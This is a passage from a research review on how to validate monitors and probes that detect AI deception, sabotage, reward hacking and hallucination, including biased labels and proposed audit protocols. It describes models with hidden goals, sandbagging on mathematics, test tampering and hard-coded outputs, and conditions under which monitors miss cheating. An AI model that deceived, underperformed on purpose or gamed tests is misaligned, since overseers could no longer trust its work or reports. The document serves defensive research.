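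A few wrong labels can produce a gap like this even for a perfect detector. Suppose 2% of the responses labelled honest are really deceptive, and the detector scores every deceptive response higher than every honest one. Its apparent AUROC is 0.99. But if the team lets it flag only 1% of the "honest" responses, it has to miss half of the mislabelled ones, and it will miss about half of the correctly labelled deceptions too. This may not have happened in *AgentDecept*, where the researchers set the thresholds on neutral turns, which should contain little deception.

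The measured detection rate also depends on how researchers set the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies in a role-play test at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code set the threshold using scores for individual words or word fragments instead of whole responses. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2%. A separate reproduction in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) gave 86.7%.

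Several newer studies use evidence from outside the model's reasoning and activations. *DecepEval* (2026) compares agents' behaviour with explicit facts about each task, which helps separate deception from lack of ability. In *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), the monitor sees the reasoning but not the final answer, and for tasks with missing information a separate grader labels the final answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) uses conversations in which a dishonest agent made someone abandon a correct answer or lose more than 20 percent of their confidence in it. These labels are largely independent of a chain-of-thought monitor, but they measure what the model did or what effect it had. A test set of successful deceptions also leaves out failed attempts to deceive.

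### A narrower target

A developer may not need to know whether a model is strategically deceptive. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A detector can fulfil the weak hope even if it responds to something that merely tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehaviour. Researchers can then test whether it helps to catch that misbehaviour. Smith and colleagues likewise say that detecting specific, observable faults in current models would be useful, though it is a different goal from detecting strategic deception.

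In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) choose a narrower target, "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements that the model believes to be false, whatever it intends by them. Smith and colleagues had considered this target and expected reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs to cause much the same problems. Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce these problems by training their probes mainly on falsehoods that can be identified from the transcript itself, such as when a model misreports the result of a tool it has just used. Taking Claude Fable 5's verdicts as correct, they estimate that 0.74% of the labels on their 163,016 transcripts are wrong.

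The researchers tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, an instruction to complete a hidden second task. The instruction determined which runs contained sabotage, and a model judge marked the step where it began. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. Since the judge and that monitor are both language models that read transcripts, any errors they share should raise the monitor's score, which makes the probe's small lead more credible. The agents sabotaged their work on instruction, so the scores may not carry over to an agent that does so unprompted. Still, the labels identify sabotage, which is what a company would want to stop regardless of what the agent believed.

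The narrower target helps less with hidden goals. Two models can deny having the same goal in identical words when only one of them is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes had an AUROC above 90% on five of eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The researchers based the labels on what each model had been trained to do, and kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not. The probes didn't use the written reasoning, so they didn't share the monitor's signal, but the test again left out lies that weren't evident in that reasoning.

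The eighth model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and behaves normally with free users. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials. But if the model has the same beliefs with every customer, the probe missed nearly all of its lies to free users.

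Another model deliberately underperforms in mathematics, and the probe's AUROC on its denials was only 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that the model may not believe it has this goal when someone asks about it. The AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Their explanation may well be right, although Cooney and colleagues had found that models of this type reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions. But if researchers question a label only when it conflicts with the probe's output, they are doing a form of discrepant analysis, which favours the probe.

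## How large the inflation is in practice

The four views differ partly on how much the bias matters. People who use model judges expect it to be small, while people who insist on independent labels think it can make a poor monitor look like a good one.

Worked examples can't settle the disagreement, because someone has to choose how often the reviewer copies the monitor or how many errors the two share. Studies that compare accuracy under different labels or study designs are better evidence. Most of these studies cover medical tests and hallucination detectors, and very few cover monitors for misbehaviour.

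Biased labels can change a score, a ranking or a decision. Suppose they raise the apparent sensitivity of one monitor from 60% to 75% and of another from 50% to 65%. Both scores are too high, but a team choosing between the monitors still picks the better one. The bias would change the team's decision if, for example, the team required a sensitivity of at least 70% before relying on a monitor.

### Average effects in medicine

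The largest comparison that includes incorporation bias is *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, by Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006). They collected 31 meta-analyses covering 487 studies, with each meta-analysis pooling studies of one medical test. They estimated how reported accuracy differed between studies with and without each of 13 design faults, adjusting for the others. Only one study had none of the faults.

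They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive test in people with the disease divided by the odds of a positive test in people without it:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] / [(1 − specificity) / specificity]

A useless test has a diagnostic odds ratio of 1. The monitor in the 10,000-transcript example, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, has a ratio of 28.5, close to the median of 30 in the 31 meta-analyses. The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the ratio in studies with a fault divided by the ratio in studies without it. A value above 1 means that the faulty studies report higher accuracy.

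The last column below converts each estimate into the sensitivity that the 60% monitor would appear to have if its specificity stayed at 95%.

| Fault | Studies with the fault | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incorporation | 24 | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.8) | 68% (51% to 81%) |
| Differential verification | 99 | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.9) | 71% (57% to 81%) |
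| Partial verification | 34 | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.7) | 62% (51% to 72%) |
| Severe cases with healthy controls | 5 | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) | 88% (47% to 98%) |

All four intervals include 1, so the incorporation estimate is compatible with no effect, but it is also compatible with a large overestimate. Two years earlier, *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2004) had reviewed the research on such faults and found that evidence on incorporation bias was lacking, and the 24 studies added only a little.

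The highest estimate, for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, is the least certain because it comes from only two meta-analyses. The overestimate was very large in one, on a test for a type of bacterial infection, and much smaller in the other, on a questionnaire about alcohol.

The estimate of 1.1 for partial verification does not show that the bias is small, because an odds ratio can stay the same while sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions. When the team in the earlier example reviewed every flagged transcript but only a tenth of the others, apparent sensitivity was 93.8% and apparent specificity 65.5%. Both are badly wrong, yet the odds ratio is (120 × 931)/(8 × 490), or 28.5, the same as the true value. Leaving out nine tenths of the unflagged transcripts divides both the misses and the correctly cleared transcripts by ten, so the odds ratio does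 not change. Incorporation usually raises both sensitivity and specificity, so it is more likely to show up in an odds ratio.

The larger figure that people sometimes quote for incorporation bias is the 1.6 in the table, which is for differential verification. The Catalog of Bias entry on incorporation bias reports it as odds ratios 60% higher on average in studies with two or more reference standards than in studies with one. Incorporation most often happens with composite reference standards, and for studies that used these, Rutjes and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.9 (0.5 to 1.8).

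An earlier study, *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999), used none of the same meta-analyses and found stronger effects. It estimated a ratio of 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) for differential verification and 1.3 (1.0 to 1.9) for studies in which the people interpreting the reference test knew the index test's result. Knowing that result is the closest medical equivalent of a reviewer seeing the monitor's flags, and Kohn and colleagues count it as incorporation bias. For studies without full blinding, Rutjes and colleagues found only 1.1 (0.8 to 1.6), but 216 of their 487 studies did not report whether anyone was blinded. Their intervals are wider partly because their method allows a fault to have different effects on different tests.

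The effects seem to differ between tests. In *How does study quality affect the results of a diagnostic meta-analysis?*, Westwood, Whiting and Kleijnen (2005) examined tests for urinary tract infections in children. The design features associated with accuracy varied from test to test, and changed when larger studies were given more weight. A team therefore can't correct its monitor's score by dividing it by an average inflation figure from medicine.

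The average could also understate the problem for monitors of rare faults. In the 10,000-transcript example, a reviewer who copied about 5% of the monitor's verdicts would raise the odds ratio by a factor of 1.4, compared with working blind. Copying 30% would raise it by a factor of 5.7. If half of the transcripts were bad, the reviewer would have to copy about 12% to raise it by a factor of 1.4. Diseases are often fairly common among patients sent for testing, so the same degree of incorporation may inflate the odds ratio more in a study of rare misbehaviour than in a diagnostic study.

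### A test that was part of its own reference standard

*Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* (Karch, Koch and colleagues, 2016) simulated a real case of incorporation. Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease is a fatal brain disease that only an autopsy can confirm. To diagnose it in a living patient, doctors look for rapidly worsening dementia, at least two of four clinical symptoms, and a positive result on at least one of three tests. One of these tests detects a protein called 14-3-3 in the spinal fluid. A positive result on it can therefore help establish the diagnosis but isn't enough alone.

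They tried 378 combinations of assumptions, and for each they simulated 10,000 studies of 5,000 patients. In the combination they considered most realistic, 10% of the patients had the disease, and the 14-3-3 test had a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 70%.

| Reference standard | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Criteria for living patients, including 14-3-3 | about 95% | about 75% |
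| Autopsy only | about 90% | below 50% |
| Autopsy where available, otherwise the criteria | about 95% | about 75% |
| True value | 90% | 70% |

Incorporation inflated both measures by about 5 percentage points. Of the 4,500 patients without the disease, the criteria wrongly diagnosed about 450, and 400 of these had a false positive 14-3-3 result that was counted as a correct detection.

Autopsy was a perfect reference standard that didn't include the test, yet it gave a much worse estimate of specificity because of which patients had one. Doctors and families are more likely to want an autopsy when the 14-3-3 result conflicts with the other evidence. In the simulation, 54% of patients with a false positive result had an autopsy, but only 21% of those with a correct negative result did. A study of the autopsied patients would therefore include 730 false positives and 650 correct negatives,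 which gives a specificity of 47%.

A monitor study can go wrong in the same way. Its results can be less accurate if an excellent reviewer reads transcripts chosen partly by the monitor than if a mediocre reviewer labels every transcript and is sometimes swayed by the monitor's flags.

Across the 378 combinations, incorporation made sensitivity anywhere from 26 points too low to 24 points too high, and too high in more than three quarters of them. It made specificity up to 20 points too high. Sensitivity could be too low when the 14-3-3 test rarely gave false alarms. The test then correctly cleared patients whom the criteria had wrongly diagnosed, and each of them counted as a miss. In such cases sensitivity falls while specificity rises, so an odds ratio could miss even incorporation bias.

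The simulation always assumed a strong correlation (0.8) between 14-3-3 and the full criteria, based on German patient data. The 5-point inflation may not apply to a test with more or less influence on the diagnosis.

### Scores and rankings of hallucination detectors

For AI, the most direct evidence comes from scoring the same detectors on the same answers with different labels. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Progress* with six hallucination detectors, using answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to questions from three datasets. One set of labels came from word overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3), and the other came from GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

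Of the 36 scores, 28 were lower with the judge's labels. The average AUROC fell from 0.743 to 0.621 on Mistral's answers, but only from 0.681 to 0.658 on Llama's. The paper's headline figure is a drop of "up to 45.9%", for a detector based on perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's words were under its own predictions. That detector's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper gets 45.9% by dividing the drop by the lower score, and dividing by the starting score gives 31%. But the detector lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

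The ranking changed too. These are the results for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches:

| Detector | AUROC, word-overlap labels | AUROC, judge's labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

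Semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first. It ranked first in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset with word-overlap labels, but in all six with the judge's labels. The two sets of labels agreed more when the prompt contained five example answers, probably because the models then wrote in the same style as the reference answers.

Answer length probably explains much of the difference, as it did in Santilli and colleagues' experiments. Word overlap penalises long answers, and on Mistral's answers the scores from effective rank and EigenScore correlated with length at 0.80 and 0.89. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's NQ-Open answers four times, without adding any information, an AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964. Length may not explain all of the difference, though, because perplexity had the largest fall even though it correlated negatively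 with length on Mistral's answers.

The judge's labels also contain errors. People checked 200 of the answers and agreed with 74% of the judge's hallucination labels, compared with 40% of those from word overlap. The researchers chose many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both methods are probably more accurate on ordinary answers. Still, word overlap is clearly less accurate than the judge. If its errors were independent of the detectors' errors, they would usually have lowered the detectors' scores more than the judge's errors did. The detectors mostly scored higher against word overlap than against the judge, which is good evidence that word overlap and the detectors share errors.

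#### Labels that err in one direction

Better judges can still make systematic mistakes if their instructions define the fault badly. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model judges with human labels. Three small models each answered the same 300 questions, drawn from three datasets. One person labelled all 900 answers, and a second labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90.3%.

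The human labels were about factual correctness. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model adds that Paris is the capital of France, the answer is correct. The first instruction for the judges was stricter, because it defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support. The second explained that extra information is not a hallucination unless it is false. Adding up the results for the three answering models gives:

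| Judge | Instruction | Correct answers labelled as hallucinations (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | Strict | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Revised | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | Strict | 255 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | Revised | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Revised | 54 | 58 |

GPT-5.4 rejected three quarters of the correct answers under the strict instruction. This may be because it followed the instruction most closely, not because it was the least capable judge, since the instruction and the human labels used different criteria. To check the cause, Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from a set of answers and judged them again with the strict instruction. The share of correct answers labelled as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so extra details caused more than half of these errors.

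The study did not score any detectors, so it doesn't show that the label errors inflate measured accuracy, and they could lower it instead. Suppose a detector flags 60% of the hallucinations and 20% of the correct answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. Against GPT-5.4's strict labels, its measured AUROC would be 0.60 if its false alarms were unrelated to GPT-5.4's. If it raised false alarms only on answers that GPT-5.4 also rejected, the measured AUROC would be 0.71, very close to the true value despite the poor labels.

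#### An audit of rankings

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, compressed to run on ordinary devices. On 200 trivia questions, the detectors ranked in nearly opposite orders on the two models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because with only four detectors, a correlation at least that negative would occur by chance one time in six. The models also gave only 12 and 5 correct answers, so the AUROCs are very imprecise.

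The reversal is also not evidence about the labels, because the same method labelled both models' answers. Mittal and Mittal plan to relabel the answers with a model judge and another automated method, but have not reported results.

Mittal and Mittal's second experiment is more relevant, although it changed the questions as well as the labels. On the trivia questions, labelled mainly by exact matching, the detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.89. On TruthfulQA, labelled by word overlap with lists of right and wrong answers, the AUROCs ranged from 0.46 to 0.59. They blame the lower scores on the labels, because about 60% of the answers were labelled correct, when models of this size usually get less than 30% right.

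Bad labels probably account for part of the drop. Suppose 30% of the answers were correct, all of those were labeled correct, and half of the answers labeled correct were actually wrong. If these errors were independent of the detectors' scores, the average AUROC would fall from 0.81 to about 0.65. The observed average was 0.53, so either the labels were even worse or the detectors are less accurate on TruthfulQA. Lower accuracy is quite likely, since a model may repeat the same misconception every time.

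### From scores to decisions

These studies concern different faults, and most of them stop at the score or the ranking:

| Study | Fault in the labels | Changed score | Changed ranking | Changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutjes and colleagues | Incorporation, among others | Uncertain | Not tested | Not tested |
| Karch and colleagues, criteria for living patients | Incorporation | Yes, in simulation | Not tested | Not tested |
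| Karch and colleagues, autopsy only | Partial verification | Yes, in simulation | Possible | Possible |
| Janiak and colleagues | Errors shared with detectors | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Errors mostly in one direction | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mittal and Mittal | Many wrong labels | Probably | Not tested | Not tested |

Only the two medical studies include incorporation in the strict sense, where the test's own result helps decide the label. The closest AI equivalent is Chen and colleagues' comparison. One detector ranked first against human labels, but when a judge made the labels, two variants of that judge gained enough accuracy to overtake the detector. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's *PARALLAX* also found inflated scores, but these were caused by test cases that revealed the answer.

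Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease provides the best example of a decision that could have gone wrong. A 2012 American study compared 14-3-3 with another protein, tau, only in patients who had been autopsied. Doctors and families had seen the 14-3-3 results but not the tau results, so only 14-3-3 could influence who had an autopsy. The study reported a specificity of 40% for 14-3-3. Because the study closely resembles their most realistic simulation, Karch and colleagues think the true value was probably about 70%.

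A tau test with a specificity of 50% would then have looked like an improvement. They estimate that switching to it would have led doctors in Germany to wrongly suspect this incurable disease in another 1,000 patients a year, some of whom might have had treatable conditions. The danger came from partial verification, not incorporation.

Choosing a hallucination detector by the wrong labels seems to lower performance moderately. If a team had used word overlap to pick the best detector in each of Janiak and colleagues' six combinations, its picks would have had an AUROC 0.06 lower on average than the best available detector, and 0.11 lower in the worst case, as measured against GPT-4o-mini's labels. In Chen and colleagues' study, the judge's labels made a variant of the judge look 18 points better than the alternative, when it was really 2 points worse. A team that chose the variant would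 have lost only those 2 points of accuracy, but it would have expected 93% and got 74%.

Whether a wrong score matters for a misbehaviour monitor depends on what the team uses it for. In the 10,000-transcript example, the monitor's true predictive value is 19.7%, so staff read about five flagged transcripts for each real case. With labels from the reviewer who copies 30% of the monitor's verdicts, they appear to read only about two and a half. If finding a case is worth hundreds of readings, staff should read the flags either way. The inflated figure changes whether they should read them only if a case is worth between about two and a half and five readings.

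A decision to rely on the monitor depends much more on the labels. The monitor misses 80 of the 200 cases, but if the team assumes that every unflagged transcript is benign, the monitor's apparent sensitivity is 100%, and removing other safeguards looks safe.

None of these studies measures the inflation for misbehaviour monitors. That would require scoring the same monitors on the same transcripts twice, once with labels from reviewers who saw the flags or the reasoning and once with labels that didn't depend on either. The comparison would have to include different kinds of monitor, such as a chain-of-thought monitor and an activation probe, to show whether the ranking changes. The team would also have to say beforehand what accuracy it required if it wanted to know whether a decision changes.

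Duzan and Cooper Stickland's small check comes closest to such a comparison, although it concerns irrelevant influences, not misbehaviour. Their blind human reader saw none of the monitor's flags, yet using that reader's labels as ground truth would have hidden 39 of the monitor's 40 misses. That distortion is far larger than the medical averages suggest.

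## Validation designs that keep the monitor out of the label

Duzan and Cooper Stickland's reader never saw the monitor's flags and still missed nearly everything the monitor missed, so hiding the flags is not enough to make labels independent. The labels must also be based on evidence that the monitor lacks, and someone has to check outputs that the monitor did not flag.

The five designs below are proposals. They combine methods that researchers have mostly used separately, and each leaves at least one fault in place.

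| Proposed design | Fault it removes | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, random audit of flagged and unflagged outputs | Partial and differential verification, copied flags | Reviewers' own errors, including any the monitor shares |
| Labels from evidence the monitor can't read | Incorporation through a shared signal | Reference error, where a fault leaves no trace in that evidence |
| Constructed cases with matched benign ones | Most reference error | Spectrum bias |
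| Two label sources, with bounds | False confidence about dependent errors | Bounds that may be wide, or wrong if the assumed range is wrong |
| Checks for leakage | None directly, but they can expose incorporation and giveaway clues | Leaks that nobody thought to check for |

### Auditing unflagged outputs

Reviewers label a shuffled mix of flagged and unflagged outputs without seeing the monitor's scores. The unflagged outputs are sampled at random, and the team then weights each reviewed case to account for the unread ones it represents.

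The main drawback is reading time. In the 10,000-transcript example, reading 939 of the 9,390 unflagged transcripts gave a range of 43% to 78% for the monitor's sensitivity. Reading four times as many, 3,756, would turn up about 32 of the 80 missed cases and roughly halve that range, to about 51% to 69%. At ten minutes a transcript, reading the larger sample would take one person about 16 weeks.

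Reviewers won't always be able to decide whether something is misbehaviour, and a few unclear verdicts can affect the estimate as much as sampling error does. If they marked another 16 of the 3,756 as unclear, the estimated sensitivity would be 60% counting those as benign and 50% counting them as misbehaviour, so the team should report both figures.

A team can learn more from reading the same number of outputs if it samples some more heavily than others, as long as it knows every output's chance of selection and no chance is zero. The monitor's own score can guide the sampling, because outputs just below the threshold probably include more misses than those with the lowest scores. But the score doesn't help the team find cheating that the monitor rated as perfectly safe. For that, the team needs a second signal that has little to do with the monitor. For a chain-of-thought monitor, this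 could be a log of which transcripts include edits to a test file.

Suppose the team uses the log to pick out 900 of the unflagged transcripts, and these contain 60 of the 80 misses. The team reads half of the 900 and a tenth of the other 8,490, or 1,299 in all. On average, it finds 30 misses among the 900 and 2 among the rest, and reweighting gives an estimate of 30 × 2 + 2 × 10, or 80. This estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 2,350 transcripts. If the log were useless for finding misses, the estimate would still be right on average, but only as precise as one from about 1,020 random transcripts. The estimate also depends heavily on the few misses found outside the 900. About one time in eight, the team would find none of the 20 misses there.

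Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a similar method on six classifiers. They divided the items into groups and, within each group, sampled more heavily where a rough score suggested an error. On images of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way estimated the error rate with about one-ninth the mean squared error of random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by the rough score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient. The gains aren't guaranteed, since on a second set of digits the groups made the score less useful. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also assume that the labels are always correct, so their method doesn't correct for reviewers' mistakes.

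No audit of a practical size can rule out very rare faults. Anthropic's search for past incidents left about 472 million transcripts that its filter had not selected. If the company had read a random 30,000 of these and found no incidents, the 95% upper limit would still be about one incident in 10,000 transcripts, or some 47,000 in all. For faults this rare, the team needs a second signal that finds most of them, and it can't be sure it has one.

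### Labels from evidence the monitor can't read

Coding tasks are the best source of evidence independent of the monitor, because a computer can run the program. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), a model writes short Python programs and sees two of the three test cases for each. The hidden third test checks whether the program really works, regardless of what the model's reasoning says. But an ordinary bug can also make a program fail this test, so failure alone doesn't show that the model cheated.

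*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving each transcript two labels. The agent, Qwen3-8B, solved programming problems and could sometimes edit the visible tests. A GPT-5.4 judge received the original and final tests, the final code and the results of running it, and assessed whether the agent had attempted a shortcut, such as tampering with tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. The shortcut counted as successful only if the program also passed the visible tests and failed at least one of 12 hidden ones.

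On problems with editable tests, monitors trained to detect successful shortcuts had AUROCs of only 0.13 to 0.65 at detecting attempted shortcuts, so some of them rated attempts as safer than honest work. Monitors trained on attempts scored 0.96 to 0.998. A team that took its labels only from hidden tests would count a monitor's flags on failed attempts as false alarms.

However, the labels for attempts still share some evidence with the monitor. The most accurate version of *HACKTRACE* combines the agent's activations with features of the final code and tests, and the judge's input included some of the same features. A fixed rule also labeled 36,661 transcripts "no cheating" because the agent had failed the visible tests and left them unchanged. A monitor that can detect whether the tests changed has an advantage on these transcripts, so the AUROC of 0.997 may be slightly too high. Jiang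 and colleagues had people recheck 305 transcripts with help from a language model and without seeing the labels, and these reviewers agreed with 97.0% of the labels. This agreement is reassuring about careless errors, but less so about errors that come from reading the same code.

System logs and source documents can also provide evidence for labels that is independent of the monitor. Logs show which files an agent opened or deleted, regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning. Source documents are independent evidence for a hallucination detector that reads only the answer, but not for one that compares the answer with the document, because the reviewer and the detector can misread the same passage.

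### Constructed cases, reported separately

A team can measure detection quite precisely with a small number of constructed cases, because it knows where the faults are. With 200 constructed cheats, a 90% detection rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, while the audit above needed thousands of transcripts for a margin of 9. But this precision applies only to the constructed cases, and mixing them with natural ones hides the difference in detection rates. If a team added 800 constructed cheats, of which the monitor catches 90%, to the 200 natural ones, of which it catches 60%, the combined sensitivity would be 84%, a figure that mostly reflects how many cases the team chose to construct.

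The proposal is therefore to report natural and constructed cases in separate tables and never average them. The matched benign cases also need their own row. If a monitor flags 90% of planted cheats, 60% of the matched benign cases and 5% of ordinary benign transcripts, it is reacting more to the set-up than to the cheating.

### Two label sources and a range of answers

When no outside evidence establishes the correct labels, a team can use two imperfect label sources that are likely to make different mistakes. The team scores the monitor against each source separately, then works out which values of the monitor's true sensitivity are compatible with both results.

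For example, reviewer A reads each transcript's reasoning, catches 70% of the misbehaviour and clears 99% of the benign transcripts. Reviewer B sees only the actions, catches 50% and clears 98%. The monitor's apparent sensitivity is 60.1% against A's labels and 23.6% against B's. The team knows both reviewers' error rates but not how strongly their errors correlate with the monitor's.

Let S be the monitor's true sensitivity, s a reviewer's sensitivity, and r the correlation between their verdicts among misbehaving transcripts. Then

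share of misbehaving transcripts that both catch = S × s + r × √[S(1 − S) × s(1 − s)]

Shared false alarms follow a formula of the same form, and the example assumes the same r for both. For each value of r, the team can find the S that reproduces the observed overlap between flags and "bad" labels:

| Assumed correlation | True sensitivity implied by A's labels | True sensitivity implied by B's labels |
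|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 99% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 62% | No value fits |
| 0.3 | 42% | No value fits |

Since A reads the same text as the monitor, the team might consider correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 plausible for A and 0 to 0.1 for B. A's labels are then consistent with a sensitivity of 42% to 82%, and B's with 22% to 60%. The two ranges overlap from 42% to 60%. The true sensitivity in this example is 60%, which is at the top of the overlap because B's errors happen to be independent of the monitor's.

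The comparison can also expose a bad assumption. If the team had assumed a correlation between 0 and 0.1 for both reviewers, A's labels would allow only 82% to 99%, which doesn't overlap with B's range.

Most of the corrections for imperfect labels in the 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues produce a single number, but one gives an upper and a lower bound. For monitors, bounds are usually more honest, even though they can be too wide to be much use. The range above would be wider if it included sampling error and any uncertainty about the reviewers' error rates.

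### Checking for leaks

A team can test whether its labels depend on the monitor's signal by relabelling a random sample with that signal hidden. In the example where incriminating wording misled both the monitor and the reviewer, the reviewer labelled 29% of flagged transcripts and 0.6% of unflagged ones as bad. A reviewer who saw only the actions, like B above, would label 11% and 2.4% as bad. A shift like this, down for flagged transcripts and up for unflagged ones, is a strong sign that the reasoning had influenced the original labels, but it doesn't show which labels are more accurate. The true shares are 19.7% and 0.9%, so both reviewers are far off, in opposite directions.

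The other check is to score something trivial, such as the length of the output, against the same labels. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu call a high score validated only if its 95% interval lies above an AUROC of 0.80 and it beats their text baseline by more than 0.05. They chose that margin because it is about twice the typical uncertainty in their scores. They also check that the detector does no better than chance on randomly shuffled labels. This guards against flukes, but it can't reveal a leak, because a detector that exploits a leaked clue also drops to chance on shuffled labels.

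A poor trivial baseline rules out only the clue that it uses. A team therefore needs several, chosen with the particular monitor in mind.

### A protocol for a hallucination detector

This proposed protocol is for a detector that scores answers to factual questions.

1. Decide what counts as a hallucination, including whether a correct answer may add true details that the reference lacks.
2. Collect ordinary answers from the model that the detector will monitor. Don't ask it to make mistakes.
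3. Run the detector, store its scores where the labellers can't see them, and divide the answers into bands by score and by length. Draw a random sample from every band and record the chances.
4. Have two people label each sampled answer independently. They should compare it with the reference first and look up any claim that the reference doesn't settle. Record when they do so, which Valjakka and colleagues regret not having done.
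5. Have a third person decide the disagreements and recheck a random share of the agreements.
6. If a model judge labels the remaining answers, give it the same definition as the people, and measure its errors separately for flagged and unflagged answers. Then use the human labels to correct its results.
7. Score answer length as if it were a detector, and report the real detector's accuracy within each length band.

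Step 6 needs real answers, not just a few test questions. All seven judges in Valjakka and colleagues' study passed a simple six-case check of whether they could follow the definition, but one of them, Llama-3-8B, then missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral-7B's answers. Longer instructions brought no consistent improvement.

The protocol is practical with a modest number of labels because hallucinations are common in many question sets. If 40% of answers are wrong, labelling 1,000 randomly chosen answers estimates a sensitivity of 60% with a margin of error of about 5 points. If misbehaviour occurred in only 2% of cases, the same number of labels would give a margin of about 21 points.

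Labellers will probably pass many false claims that are too obscure for anyone to look up. If the detector passes them too, its measured sensitivity will be too high. The protocol also can't establish why the detector works, since a detector could score well by recognising difficult topics without detecting whether the model was unsure. Finally, with only one label per answer, a team can't test whether the detector can find the false sentence in a long reply.

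### A protocol for a chain-of-thought monitor on coding tasks

Here the monitor reads an agent's reasoning and flags cheating, so the labels should come from what the agent did.

1. List the actions that count as cheating, such as editing tests, hard-coding outputs or treating the visible inputs as special cases. Label attempts and successes separately.
2. Keep a copy of the original tests and a set of hidden tests where the agent can't reach them, and log every change to a file.
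3. Run the monitor on all transcripts. Send every flag to the reviewers, along with a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. Sample more heavily where a test file changed, where the program passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, or where the reasoning was very short.
4. Show reviewers the task, the code, the changes to files and the test results, but not the reasoning or the monitor's verdict. Let them answer "unclear".
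5. Once they have recorded a verdict, show them the reasoning and ask for a second one. Score the monitor against both.
6. Run some impossible tasks alongside nearly identical possible ones, and report these results in a separate table.
7. Compare cheating and honest transcripts on the same problem. Otherwise a monitor can score well just by recognising which problems tempt the agent to cheat.
8. Score two trivial baselines, the length of the reasoning and whether any test file changed.

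The advice on short reasoning comes from *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), which trained models with flawed rewards until they cheated on at least 59% of coding tasks. The monitor's worst failures were missed cases of cheating. It did well when the reasoning was long and contained a draft of the solution, and badly when the reasoning had shrunk to uninformative phrases. Using a stronger monitor helped only a little.

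The test-file baseline can be hard to beat. Where Jiang and colleagues' agent could edit the tests, 98.2% of the cheating transcripts involved a changed test. In that setting a monitor may add little to a simple comparison of files, and a team should check this before paying for the monitor. The baseline doesn't help where the agent can't edit the tests, as in some of the problems Jiang and colleagues used. They report a separate AUROC for each problem, as in step 7.

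Sample size needs planning before the study starts. Cohen and colleagues describe a bowel scan study that planned for 600 participants to measure sensitivity to within about 8 percentage points, expecting 12% of them, or 72 people, to have growths of the relevant size. If 2% of an agent's transcripts contain cheating, finding 72 cases would require about 3,600 transcripts.

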